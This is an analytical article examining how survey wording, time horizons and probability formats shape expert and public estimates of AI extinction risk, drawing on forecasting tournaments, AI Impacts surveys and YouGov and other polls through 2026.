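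| Period | AI experts, average yearly risk | Superforecasters, average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) | 0.0000125% (1 in 8 million) |
| 2031–2050 | 0.054% (1 in 1,800) | 0.0015% (1 in 67,000) |
| 2051–2100 | 0.039% (1 in 2,600) | 0.0070% (1 in 14,000) |

The yearly risk forecast by the experts rises about 22-fold after 2030, then falls by more than a quarter after 2050. The yearly risk forecast by the superforecasters rises about 120-fold after 2030, then nearly fivefold after 2050.

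Forecasts based on a constant yearly risk would look very different from the ones the groups gave. The next table shows what each group would have forecast if it had assumed the same yearly risk throughout, chosen to match either its 2030 or its 2100 forecast.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, actual | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts, constant risk matching 2030 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
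| AI experts, constant risk matching 2100 | 0.31% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, actual | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, constant risk matching 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.00035% | 0.001% |
| Superforecasters, constant risk matching 2100 | 0.039% | 0.14% | 0.38% |

A constant risk of 0.039% a year reproduces the experts' forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but their forecast for 2030 is about a fifteenth of what that rate implies. No constant risk comes close to matching the superforecasters' forecasts. Extending their 2030 forecast at the same annual rate gives a risk for 2100 almost 400 times lower than the one they forecast.

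This calculation treats a group's medians as if they were one person's beliefs, as does multiplying the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises. It would be better to do the calculation for each forecaster and then summarise the results.

### What a rising yearly risk means

The rise could occur just because forecasters expect AI to improve. It is not enough to conclude that people take a distant danger more seriously than a near one, or that they feel free to give larger numbers for dates they won't live to see.

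Suppose someone thinks AI can't cause extinction before HLMI exists, and that the risk is 0.1% a year afterwards. They also accept the 2023 survey's dates, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Their risk is then about 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.01% for the year 2027 and about 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.05% for 2047. The yearly risk rises fivefold, although they think HLMI is equally dangerous in every year it exists.

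The tournament provides some evidence that beliefs about progress affect forecasts in this way. Superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they were asked to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. Their original estimate therefore seems to be low in large part because they doubt such AI will exist in time. This doesn't explain why the most worried experts gave especially extreme forecasts only for distant dates.

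A yearly risk that later falls, like the experts', can be just as sensible. If the most dangerous time is when people first build very capable systems, the world will be safer once that time has passed. Surviving also provides evidence about the risk, so someone in 2050 who had lived alongside superhuman AI for ten years without a disaster should probably think it less dangerous than they did at the start.

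Construal level theory doesn't make a clear prediction here either. If abstract thinking makes events seem less likely, as some experiments suggest, distance should lower people's estimates of yearly risk in later years. The superforecasters' estimates would then rise less than their beliefs about AI imply, and distance would explain part of the fall in the experts' estimates. But we can't tell how large either effect is from the forecasts alone, because we don't know what the same people would have said if 2100 had felt closer.

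### Calendar dates and lengths of time

A survey's wording could change how close a date feels. In 2026, for example, "by 2050" and "within 24 years" mean the same thing, but one may feel closer. AI Impacts' questions about HLMI use lengths of time, whereas the tournament and LEAP use calendar years.

In studies of choices about money, Read and colleagues (*Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, 2005) and LeBoeuf (*Discount Rates for Time Versus Dates*, 2006) found that people are more willing to wait for a larger payment when they see the date it will arrive than when they see the length of the wait. A likely explanation is that stating the length draws attention to the waiting.

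Those experiments measured patience, and people can be impatient for a payment without doubting that it will come. The results therefore don't show whether "within 24 years" would produce higher or lower forecasts of AI catastrophe than "by 2050". But comparing these two wordings would test the effect of distance much more cleanly than comparing forecasts for 2030 and 2100, because the right answer is the same for both wordings. Any consistent difference would be a framing effect, and distance would be a plausible explanation if people also said that one version felt further away.

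### Longer periods with the same answer

People can also respond too little to the length of a period. If the yearly risk is constant and there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe in the next 25 years, the chance over 50 years is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Someone who says 5% for both periods has either concluded that the danger will be over in 25 years or thought about the catastrophe and ignored the period. In the oil-pond experiment, people were similarly insensitive to the number of birds.

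The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median probability of human extinction from nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, 1% by 2030 would imply about 3.5% by 2050 and 9.3% by 2100. Taken literally, the medians imply that all of the risk before 2050 falls in the first eight years and none in the next twenty. The war in Ukraine gave people in 2022 some reason to think the danger was greatest in the near future, but little reason to think it would disappear after 2030. Some of the flatness may come from rounding, since people who would otherwise say 1.4% often say 1%.

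The same public sample's median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI were 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The respondents clearly noticed these dates, at least the first two. This makes it less likely that they ignored the dates for nuclear war altogether, and more likely that they saw nuclear weapons as an existing danger and AI as a future one.

AI Impacts' questions about extinction are a weaker example. The 100-year limit made little difference to the answers, but researchers who expect HLMI by mid-century may reasonably think nearly all of the danger falls within 100 years.

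Shorter time limits would make a better test, as long as each person sees only one. The researchers who gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40 answered about all three periods together, and anyone who sees the periods side by side will realise that the probability should rise with the length of the period. A survey could instead ask one random group about the next 10 years and another about the next 40. If both groups gave about the same probability of an AI catastrophe, at least one group would have to be badly wrong, unless they believed the danger would be over within a decade.

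## How percentages, odds and words change the answer

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction both as a percentage and as "1 in X" odds. The answers differed by a factor of 750,000, even though the two formats can express the same probability (5% is 1 in 20).

### Two questions for the same sample

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. The graduates' median for extinction from AI was 2%.

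The organisers also ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. This time they first showed ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100.

| Question | Extinction from any cause | Extinction from AI |
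|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| "1-in-X", after the examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Size of the fall | 750,000-fold | 600,000-fold |

Some accounts of this experiment give the result as 1 in 15 million and others as 1 in 30 million. The tournament's report contains both figures, the first for extinction from any cause and the second for extinction from AI.

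The estimates fell sharply, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had very little idea what probability to assign to either.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the answers. The format might have lowered them because people mostly hear "1 in X" about lotteries and lightning, and percentages about elections and rain. The examples might also have lowered them through anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. Both medians are slightly below the probability of a newborn becoming president, and people might have settled there after deciding that extinction was even less likely. A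 researcher could separate the two explanations by showing one group the rare examples as percentages (0.00001% for the newborn) and asking another group for "1 in X" after common examples, such as rolling a five, but nobody appears to have done this.

In the first survey, the graduates gave percentages for extinction from AI by 2030, and their median was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. At least half of them were therefore willing to write a very small percentage. This suggests that the examples mattered a good deal and that the percentage format probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

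The lower numbers aren't necessarily more thoughtful, even though people gave them after seeing what rare events look like. A risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so its yearly risk of extinction is about a thousand times higher. Humans may be safer than most mammals because they are more numerous and widespread, but they also face the added risk of nuclear weapons.

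Ord and colleagues warn that the argument behind a tiny probability may be wrong, and that applies here too. Suppose a graduate has good reasons to dismiss extinction from AI, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that those reasons are mistaken, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if they are. These invented numbers alone give a risk of 1 in a million, 30 times the median answer. But this doesn't show that the 2% is right, and the right number could easily be somewhere in the enormous gap between it and the median.

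### The researchers' 5%

The best-known result of the AI Impacts surveys is that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That result would mean very little if the same researchers would have answered 1 in a million when asked in another format. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Grace first considers rounding. Someone who guesses 0.0001% but feels they should enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She grants that many of the 0% and 1% answers may be rounded from tiny probabilities. But those answers are below the median, so correcting them wouldn't change the median and would barely change the mean. Even if a third of the researchers said 1% and meant zero, the mean of 16.2% would fall by only a third of a percentage point.

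This is a good argument against rounding, but rounding doesn't explain the graduates' answers either, because their median fell from 5%, not 1%. People may choose 5% because it sounds right for something unlikely but worth worrying about, without considering 0.1%.

Grace also asks what the higher answers would mean if an answer of 5% really meant less than 1%. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Grace thinks it would be strange if many people believed the risk was above 10% but hardly anyone believed it was around 5%.

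It would be less strange if there were two camps. Suppose 45% of researchers take the danger seriously and mean what they say when they answer 10% or more, while the other 55% find the idea far-fetched and write down a smallish number. The true median could then be one in a million. The mean would change much less. Even if every answer below 10% to the broadest question meant zero, the mean would fall from 16.2% but stay above 12%. Grace's argument therefore supports the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk better than it supports the 5% median.

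She also cites the finding that researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. If examples of rare events lowered people's estimates permanently, she would expect people who often think about the subject to have come across such examples and lowered theirs. But people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it, so they are probably overrepresented in this group. The group's average could therefore be high even if reflection lowered everyone's estimate.

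Researchers who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%. As AI Impacts points out, this shows that people with a special interest in AI risk aren't responsible for the headline figure. But we would also expect this result if 5% were the number people give when they have no worked-out view.

Grace points out that the effect is extreme and that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed it only once. No one seems to have replicated the experiment with the public yet, or run any version of it with experts. The tournament's report gives "1-in-X" results only for the public.

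The effect would probably be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Many experts had a number in mind before anyone asked, and superforecasters are used to converting between formats. Both groups also used very small percentages in the tournament when they forecast extinction from AI by 2030. But an effect far smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter. If the new question lowered the AI experts' 3% forecast for 2100 by a factor of only a thousand, it would become 1 in 33,000 and would be reported very differently.

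### Small risks on a percentage scale

On a line from 0% to 100%, all the probabilities below 1% share the first hundredth. Yet getting from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million means dividing by ten six times, and five of those steps are below 1%. The difference between 40% and 60% is therefore easy to see on the line, while a risk like lightning is almost indistinguishable from one a thousand times greater.

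Instructions can make this worse. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents when AI systems might have subjective experience. They explained what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and described anything below 50% as less likely to happen than not. These instructions help a respondent choose between 49% and 51%, but not between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Respondents to the tournament's follow-up could have made the same mistake. A graduate who thought extinction was quite likely and took a bigger X to mean a bigger risk would have entered a huge number and appeared in the results as an extreme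 optimist.

Careless answers also distort results more when the true number is close to zero, because they can be too high by much more than they can be too low. If 98 people out of 100 say one in a million and the other two say 50%, the mean is about 1%, or 10,000 times what nearly everyone said. The median stays at one in a million, which is a good reason to report it for rare events, although the mean is more reliable if many of the low answers are insincere.

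Some surveys ask people to choose a range instead of writing a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' broadest question about extinction to use ranges. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question. The ranges probably explain only a small part of the difference. The audience had chosen to attend, the question had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. But ranges can limit how low the mean can go. If the lowest option is 0–20% and the analyst counts it as 10%, the mean can't be below 10% even if everyone thinks extinction is impossible.

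Respondents who write their own numbers tend to prefer round ones, especially 50%. Psychologists call the cluster of 50% answers the "fifty-fifty blip". A common explanation is that people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Nobody can tell from the number alone whether a person who wrote 50% thinks humanity's chances are even or was declining to guess. If a tenth of respondents answer 50% because they don't know, they contribute five percentage points to the mean, almost a third of the 16.2% that AI Impacts found.

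### What "somewhat likely" hides

Many polls about AI offer answers such as "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" instead of numbers. These are easier to choose between and don't force people to be more precise than their beliefs. But one person may call a 60% chance of rain "somewhat likely", and another may say the same of a 5% chance of extinction because 5% seems high for such a severe outcome.

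Organisations that communicate expert judgments sometimes try to solve this by defining each phrase as a range of numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well 1,202 people's interpretations agreed with such a scheme. Agreement was better when people saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones, and made them less prone to the fifty-fifty blip. Replacing percentages with words therefore seems a poor way to deal with people who say 50% when they don't know.

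Words also hide changes and contradictions. A person whose estimate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 may answer "not very likely" both times. If they call a catastrophe "not very likely" both by 2050 and by 2100, no one can check whether they give the later date a higher probability, as they should.

Words for probability can also imply advice. "There's a chance of disaster" and "disaster is doubtful" could both describe a 5% risk, but the first sounds like a reason to take precautions and the second like a reason to carry on. In an experiment reported in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. The experiment tested how people understand forecasts rather than how they answer polls. But if the same holds for poll answers,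 some people who call an AI catastrophe "somewhat likely" may mainly mean that governments should act.

Pollsters usually report the share of people who chose each phrase, which readers can easily mistake for a probability. If 40% of the public calls a catastrophe at least "somewhat likely", the average person could still put the chance at 5% or at 50%.

### The "rapid progress" question

Specialists made a similar mistake in 2025. LEAP had asked what share of its panel would choose each scenario of AI progress in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported the average answers, 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", as the chances of those scenarios. A footnote described the question in a third way, as asking for the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. The team later corrected the text.

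*High Chances and Close Margins* (Shen and Urminsky, 2019) reports experiments with thousands of people in which a forecast of a candidate's chance of winning and an equivalent forecast of the margin led to different beliefs. The figures for rapid progress, however, were not equivalent.

Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability of p. They expect a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is

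S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The institute scores these answers by their squared error, so a panellist's best answer is the average of the results they expect, weighted by probability. A panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to see it if it doesn't, should answer 25% (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10%). If S is the answer, and a and b are the shares expected to report rapid progress when it does and doesn't happen, the panellist's probability of rapid progress is p = (S − b) / (a − b). An answer of 23% could therefore reflect very different beliefs, depending on a and b.

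| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Few people would do this algebra in the middle of a long survey. Some panellists probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster later said he had. The correction made the report match the question, but it couldn't fix any answers that panellists had given to a different question.

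Asking about the panel made sense because whether progress has been "rapid" is a matter of judgment, and a vote in 2030 would let the institute score the forecasts. But it could have kept the vote and still asked for a probability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with the same three scenarios, asking how likely a panel of experts was to judge each one the best match. On average, economists gave "rapid" a probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

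LEAP's members answered a shorter version of that survey in February 2026, and the experts' median for "rapid" was 20%. This is close to the disputed 23%, perhaps because many of the experts had treated the original question as one about probability. But the similarity could also be a coincidence, because the 23% was a mean rather than a median and came from answers given more than six months earlier.

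In a summary with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the economists' 14% as the chance that AI progress "will most closely match" the rapid scenario. That description leaves out the panel, whose judgment could be wrong. Someone who gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, and expects the panel to misjudge it 10% of the time either way, should answer 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). When an event is unlikely, even a fairly reliable panel can be more likely to conclude wrongly that it happened than to conclude correctly that it did. The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about how likely most of the panel is to agree that AGI exists, although that question at least asked for a probability.

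## How the public judges AI dangers now and later

News stories about AI cover existing harms, such as deepfakes and biased software, as well as warnings of human extinction. Some critics say these warnings distract people from the existing harms. But the usual argument about psychological distance implies that people will barely notice a remote catastrophe next to dangers they can see.

### Headlines about catastrophe

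Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in the February and June 2024 experiments were American, and those in the May experiment were half American and half British. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing did not vary with the topic.

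Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was "within the next ten years" and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

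The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks effects that stayed significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
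| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made AI seem about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe. In June, the effect on the same question was 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. That is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after the correction.

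If the headlines had distracted people, the effects in the last three rows would be negative. The only negative effect there is a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment found a small rise instead. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so one stray result is unsurprising.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. Participants can rate both dangers highly, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave something else off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

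### Present harms and the ten-year question

In the June experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried" about present risks. One possible explanation is that danger seems smaller when it is further in the future.

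But the likelihood question covered the same ten-year period for every outcome. Biased software and misinformation already exist, so they are almost certain to cause harm in that time. Anyone who thinks extinction is less than certain should give it a lower rating, even if the two dangers feel equally close.

Present harms also differ from extinction in severity, familiarity and precedent. A person may rate job losses as more likely than extinction because a cousin has lost a job, because economists predict more losses, or because job losses are a much smaller event.

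The impact ratings are odder, because people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, and even of benefits. Few of them can believe that human extinction would matter no more than misinformation. The scale partly explains the ratings, since someone who gives job losses 8 out of 10 has only two points left for extinction. The ratings also resemble people's willingness to pay similar amounts to save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Distance in time is a poor explanation, because respondents had to suppose that the outcome had occurred.

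### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners care less about ratings than about whether people will sign a petition or call their representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction is bad at prompting such action and that talk of jobs, children and relationships is better. They have a stake in the question because they work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

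An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. Because they had to choose, they could not rate every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

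A forced choice shows which of the 18 messages is better, but not whether any of them moves people to act. The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness that the scores don't capture. People in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the results by saying that people engage with dangers they can relate to themselves. Some of their findings don't fit this explanation well. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them must be retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. They may have been thinking of grandchildren, nieces or neighbours, but that would mean a danger can move people without threatening them personally. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better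 than those about existential risk, even though few people have experienced either kind of catastrophe.

The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that its psychological explanations apply to AI. The messages differed not only in closeness but also in theme, and therefore in plausibility, familiarity and political appeal. The test also didn't measure how likely participants thought the dangers were.

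### Before and after a talk

An hour of argument can change people's views more than a headline can. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for 89 people who answered both times.

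The average estimated probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people didn't change their estimate, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
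| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense because they heard the most that was new to them. But people rated their familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have made some decide they had known very little. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, so we can infer little about the public from their initial views. Forty others answered only the first survey, so nobody knows whether the talk persuaded them. The study had no control group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they felt they were expected to. It also didn't survey anyone again weeks later.

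Even if every change was sincere, psychological distance may not explain it. Soares gave reasons for expecting a catastrophe, and people who find them convincing should raise their estimates. The survey didn't ask whether extinction felt closer afterwards.

### Whether the question names AI

In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and similar weapons at 42% and pandemics at 37%. But when the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in April 2023 about AI and eight other possible causes of extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity.

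| What people had to do | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name three likely causes of extinction | Britain, 2024 | 9% named AI |
| Pick up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% picked AI or robots |
| Say how likely AI is to end humanity | US, 2023 | 44% said at least somewhat likely |

The 9% is the share of Britons who thought of AI on their own and put it among their top three causes, while the 44% is the share of Americans who called the danger at least somewhat likely after YouGov had mentioned AI. The figures therefore don't show that five times as many Americans as Britons believe in the danger.

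Suppose a woman puts the chance of human extinction at 10% from nuclear war, 6% from climate change, 5% from a pandemic and 4% from AI. She leaves AI out of her top three causes, but when a pollster asks about AI, she says "somewhat likely" because 4% seems high for the end of humanity. Her answers are consistent, even though she counts towards the share of people who call extinction from AI at least somewhat likely and not towards the share who rank AI in their top three.

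The British list helps separate the effect of naming AI from the effect of allowing only three answers. Rethink Priorities notes that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. That should have lowered every percentage in YouGov's poll. The figure for climate change was lower, at 38%, but the figure for AI was higher. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about sounding silly. The first explanation would be an example of availability, and neither requires AI to feel distant. Climate change is also a slow danger whose worst effects lie decades away, and most people named it without being prompted.

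In the American poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked the same people about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. So at least 23% were concerned about nuclear extinction but not about extinction in general. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, though the rules of probability apply only loosely to concern. People may not have been thinking of nuclear war when they answered the general question. For AI, the figure was 46%, only three points above the general question, and that gap could be due to chance.

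Wording doesn't always matter, however. In an earlier poll of 20,810 Americans, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", just before asking about extinction. Readers complained that this might have alarmed people. For the later poll, YouGov moved the question about the pause, added the other causes and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

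Naming AI as the cause of extinction also leaves open what the AI would do, so two people who both call extinction from AI likely may have quite different events in mind. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

### Harm to oneself and harm to society

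The most direct test of social distance would be to ask the same people about the same danger to themselves, their country and humanity. No public poll appears to have done this for an AI catastrophe, but YouGov has asked Americans about AI's more ordinary effects on their own lives and on society. The figures on AI's effects so far come from YouGov's survey of February and March 2026, and the rest come from YouGov (2026), a poll taken a month later.

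| Answer | Own life or industry | Society or country |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects so far have been negative | 26% | 43% |
| AI's effects so far have been positive | 30% | 29% |
| AI's effects will be negative | 28% | 46% |
| AI's effects will be positive | 31% | 31% |
| AI will have a lot of effect | 19% | 61% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 41% of workers | 64% |

People are much more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. We would expect the opposite if nearness made dangers seem greater. Distance in time seems to make little difference to this gap, which is 17 points for effects so far and 18 points for future effects.

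People more often expect AI to have little effect on them than on society. Only 19% think it will affect their own life a lot, and more people say its effects will be neither good nor bad for them than say so for society. The simplest explanation for why people expect less harm to themselves is the unrealistic optimism they also show about their health, but that optimism should also make them expect more benefits for themselves than for society, and it doesn't.

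Much of the gap between what people expect for the country and what they expect for themselves could also be accurate. If AI eliminated one American job in ten, everyone would be right to say that it will reduce the number of jobs in the country, and most workers would still be right to expect to keep theirs. In the same poll, 36% of workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI. A pollster would have to ask workers about the average worker in their occupation to find out whether they are too optimistic about themselves.

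These results don't carry over easily to extinction, which nobody can expect to escape. A poll could test how far people stay optimistic about themselves even when that makes no sense, by asking for both their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe and the chance that AI causes human extinction.

People who use AI more seem to worry more about human extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Familiarity may have made the danger feel real. But age could explain part of the difference, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 or older, and younger people probably used AI more. Worried people may also have tried the tools to understand what others were concerned about.

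### Calling extinction likely without making it a priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

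Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and put AI in their top two priorities. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. So people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger of AI stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. This explanation relies on psychological distance, and it may be right. As evidence, they point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already common. But those two industries differ from the rest in other ways, and voters may just know more about automation there.

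Saying that voters don't care is also too strong. They could pick only two issues, and someone who thinks extinction likely in 200 years may sensibly choose the cost of living. Others may not believe any politician can prevent it. Many people who tick "likely" may also never have considered what extinction would mean, and may answer differently if asked for a number.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in autumn 2026, reports that half of Britons still use AI every week. This isn't evidence that the concern is fake, because one person who stops using a chatbot gives up something useful and does almost nothing to prevent extinction.

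### Public opinion before and after September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher estimated that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above one in ten. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how the warnings spread through newspapers and broadcasters around the world.

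Polls that repeat a question are the best guide to whether opinion later changed. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The November 2023 figure below comes from YouGov (2023), the late 2024 figure from MarketingProfs' account of YouGov's data, and the 2025 figures from YouGov (2025).

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
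| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern about AI ending humanity fell by ten points while AI was improving quickly, then recovered most of the loss. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

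Concern has grown among liberals since 2023, but the comparison can't show how much of that growth happened in September. That month, YouGov reported rising worry in both the United States and Britain, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings probably had some effect.

Psychological distance doesn't explain why only one side's judgments shifted, because a catastrophe within ten years is equally soon for liberals and conservatives. Politics is a likelier reason, and answers to other questions also differed by party. In a poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

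Some broader attitudes hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in 2023. At the end of September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. A month of warnings about extinction therefore seems to have barely changed what people expect for their own lives.

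Whether people now think extinction more *probable* is much harder to say. A reader who compares headlines might think so:

| Date | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
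| Late September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

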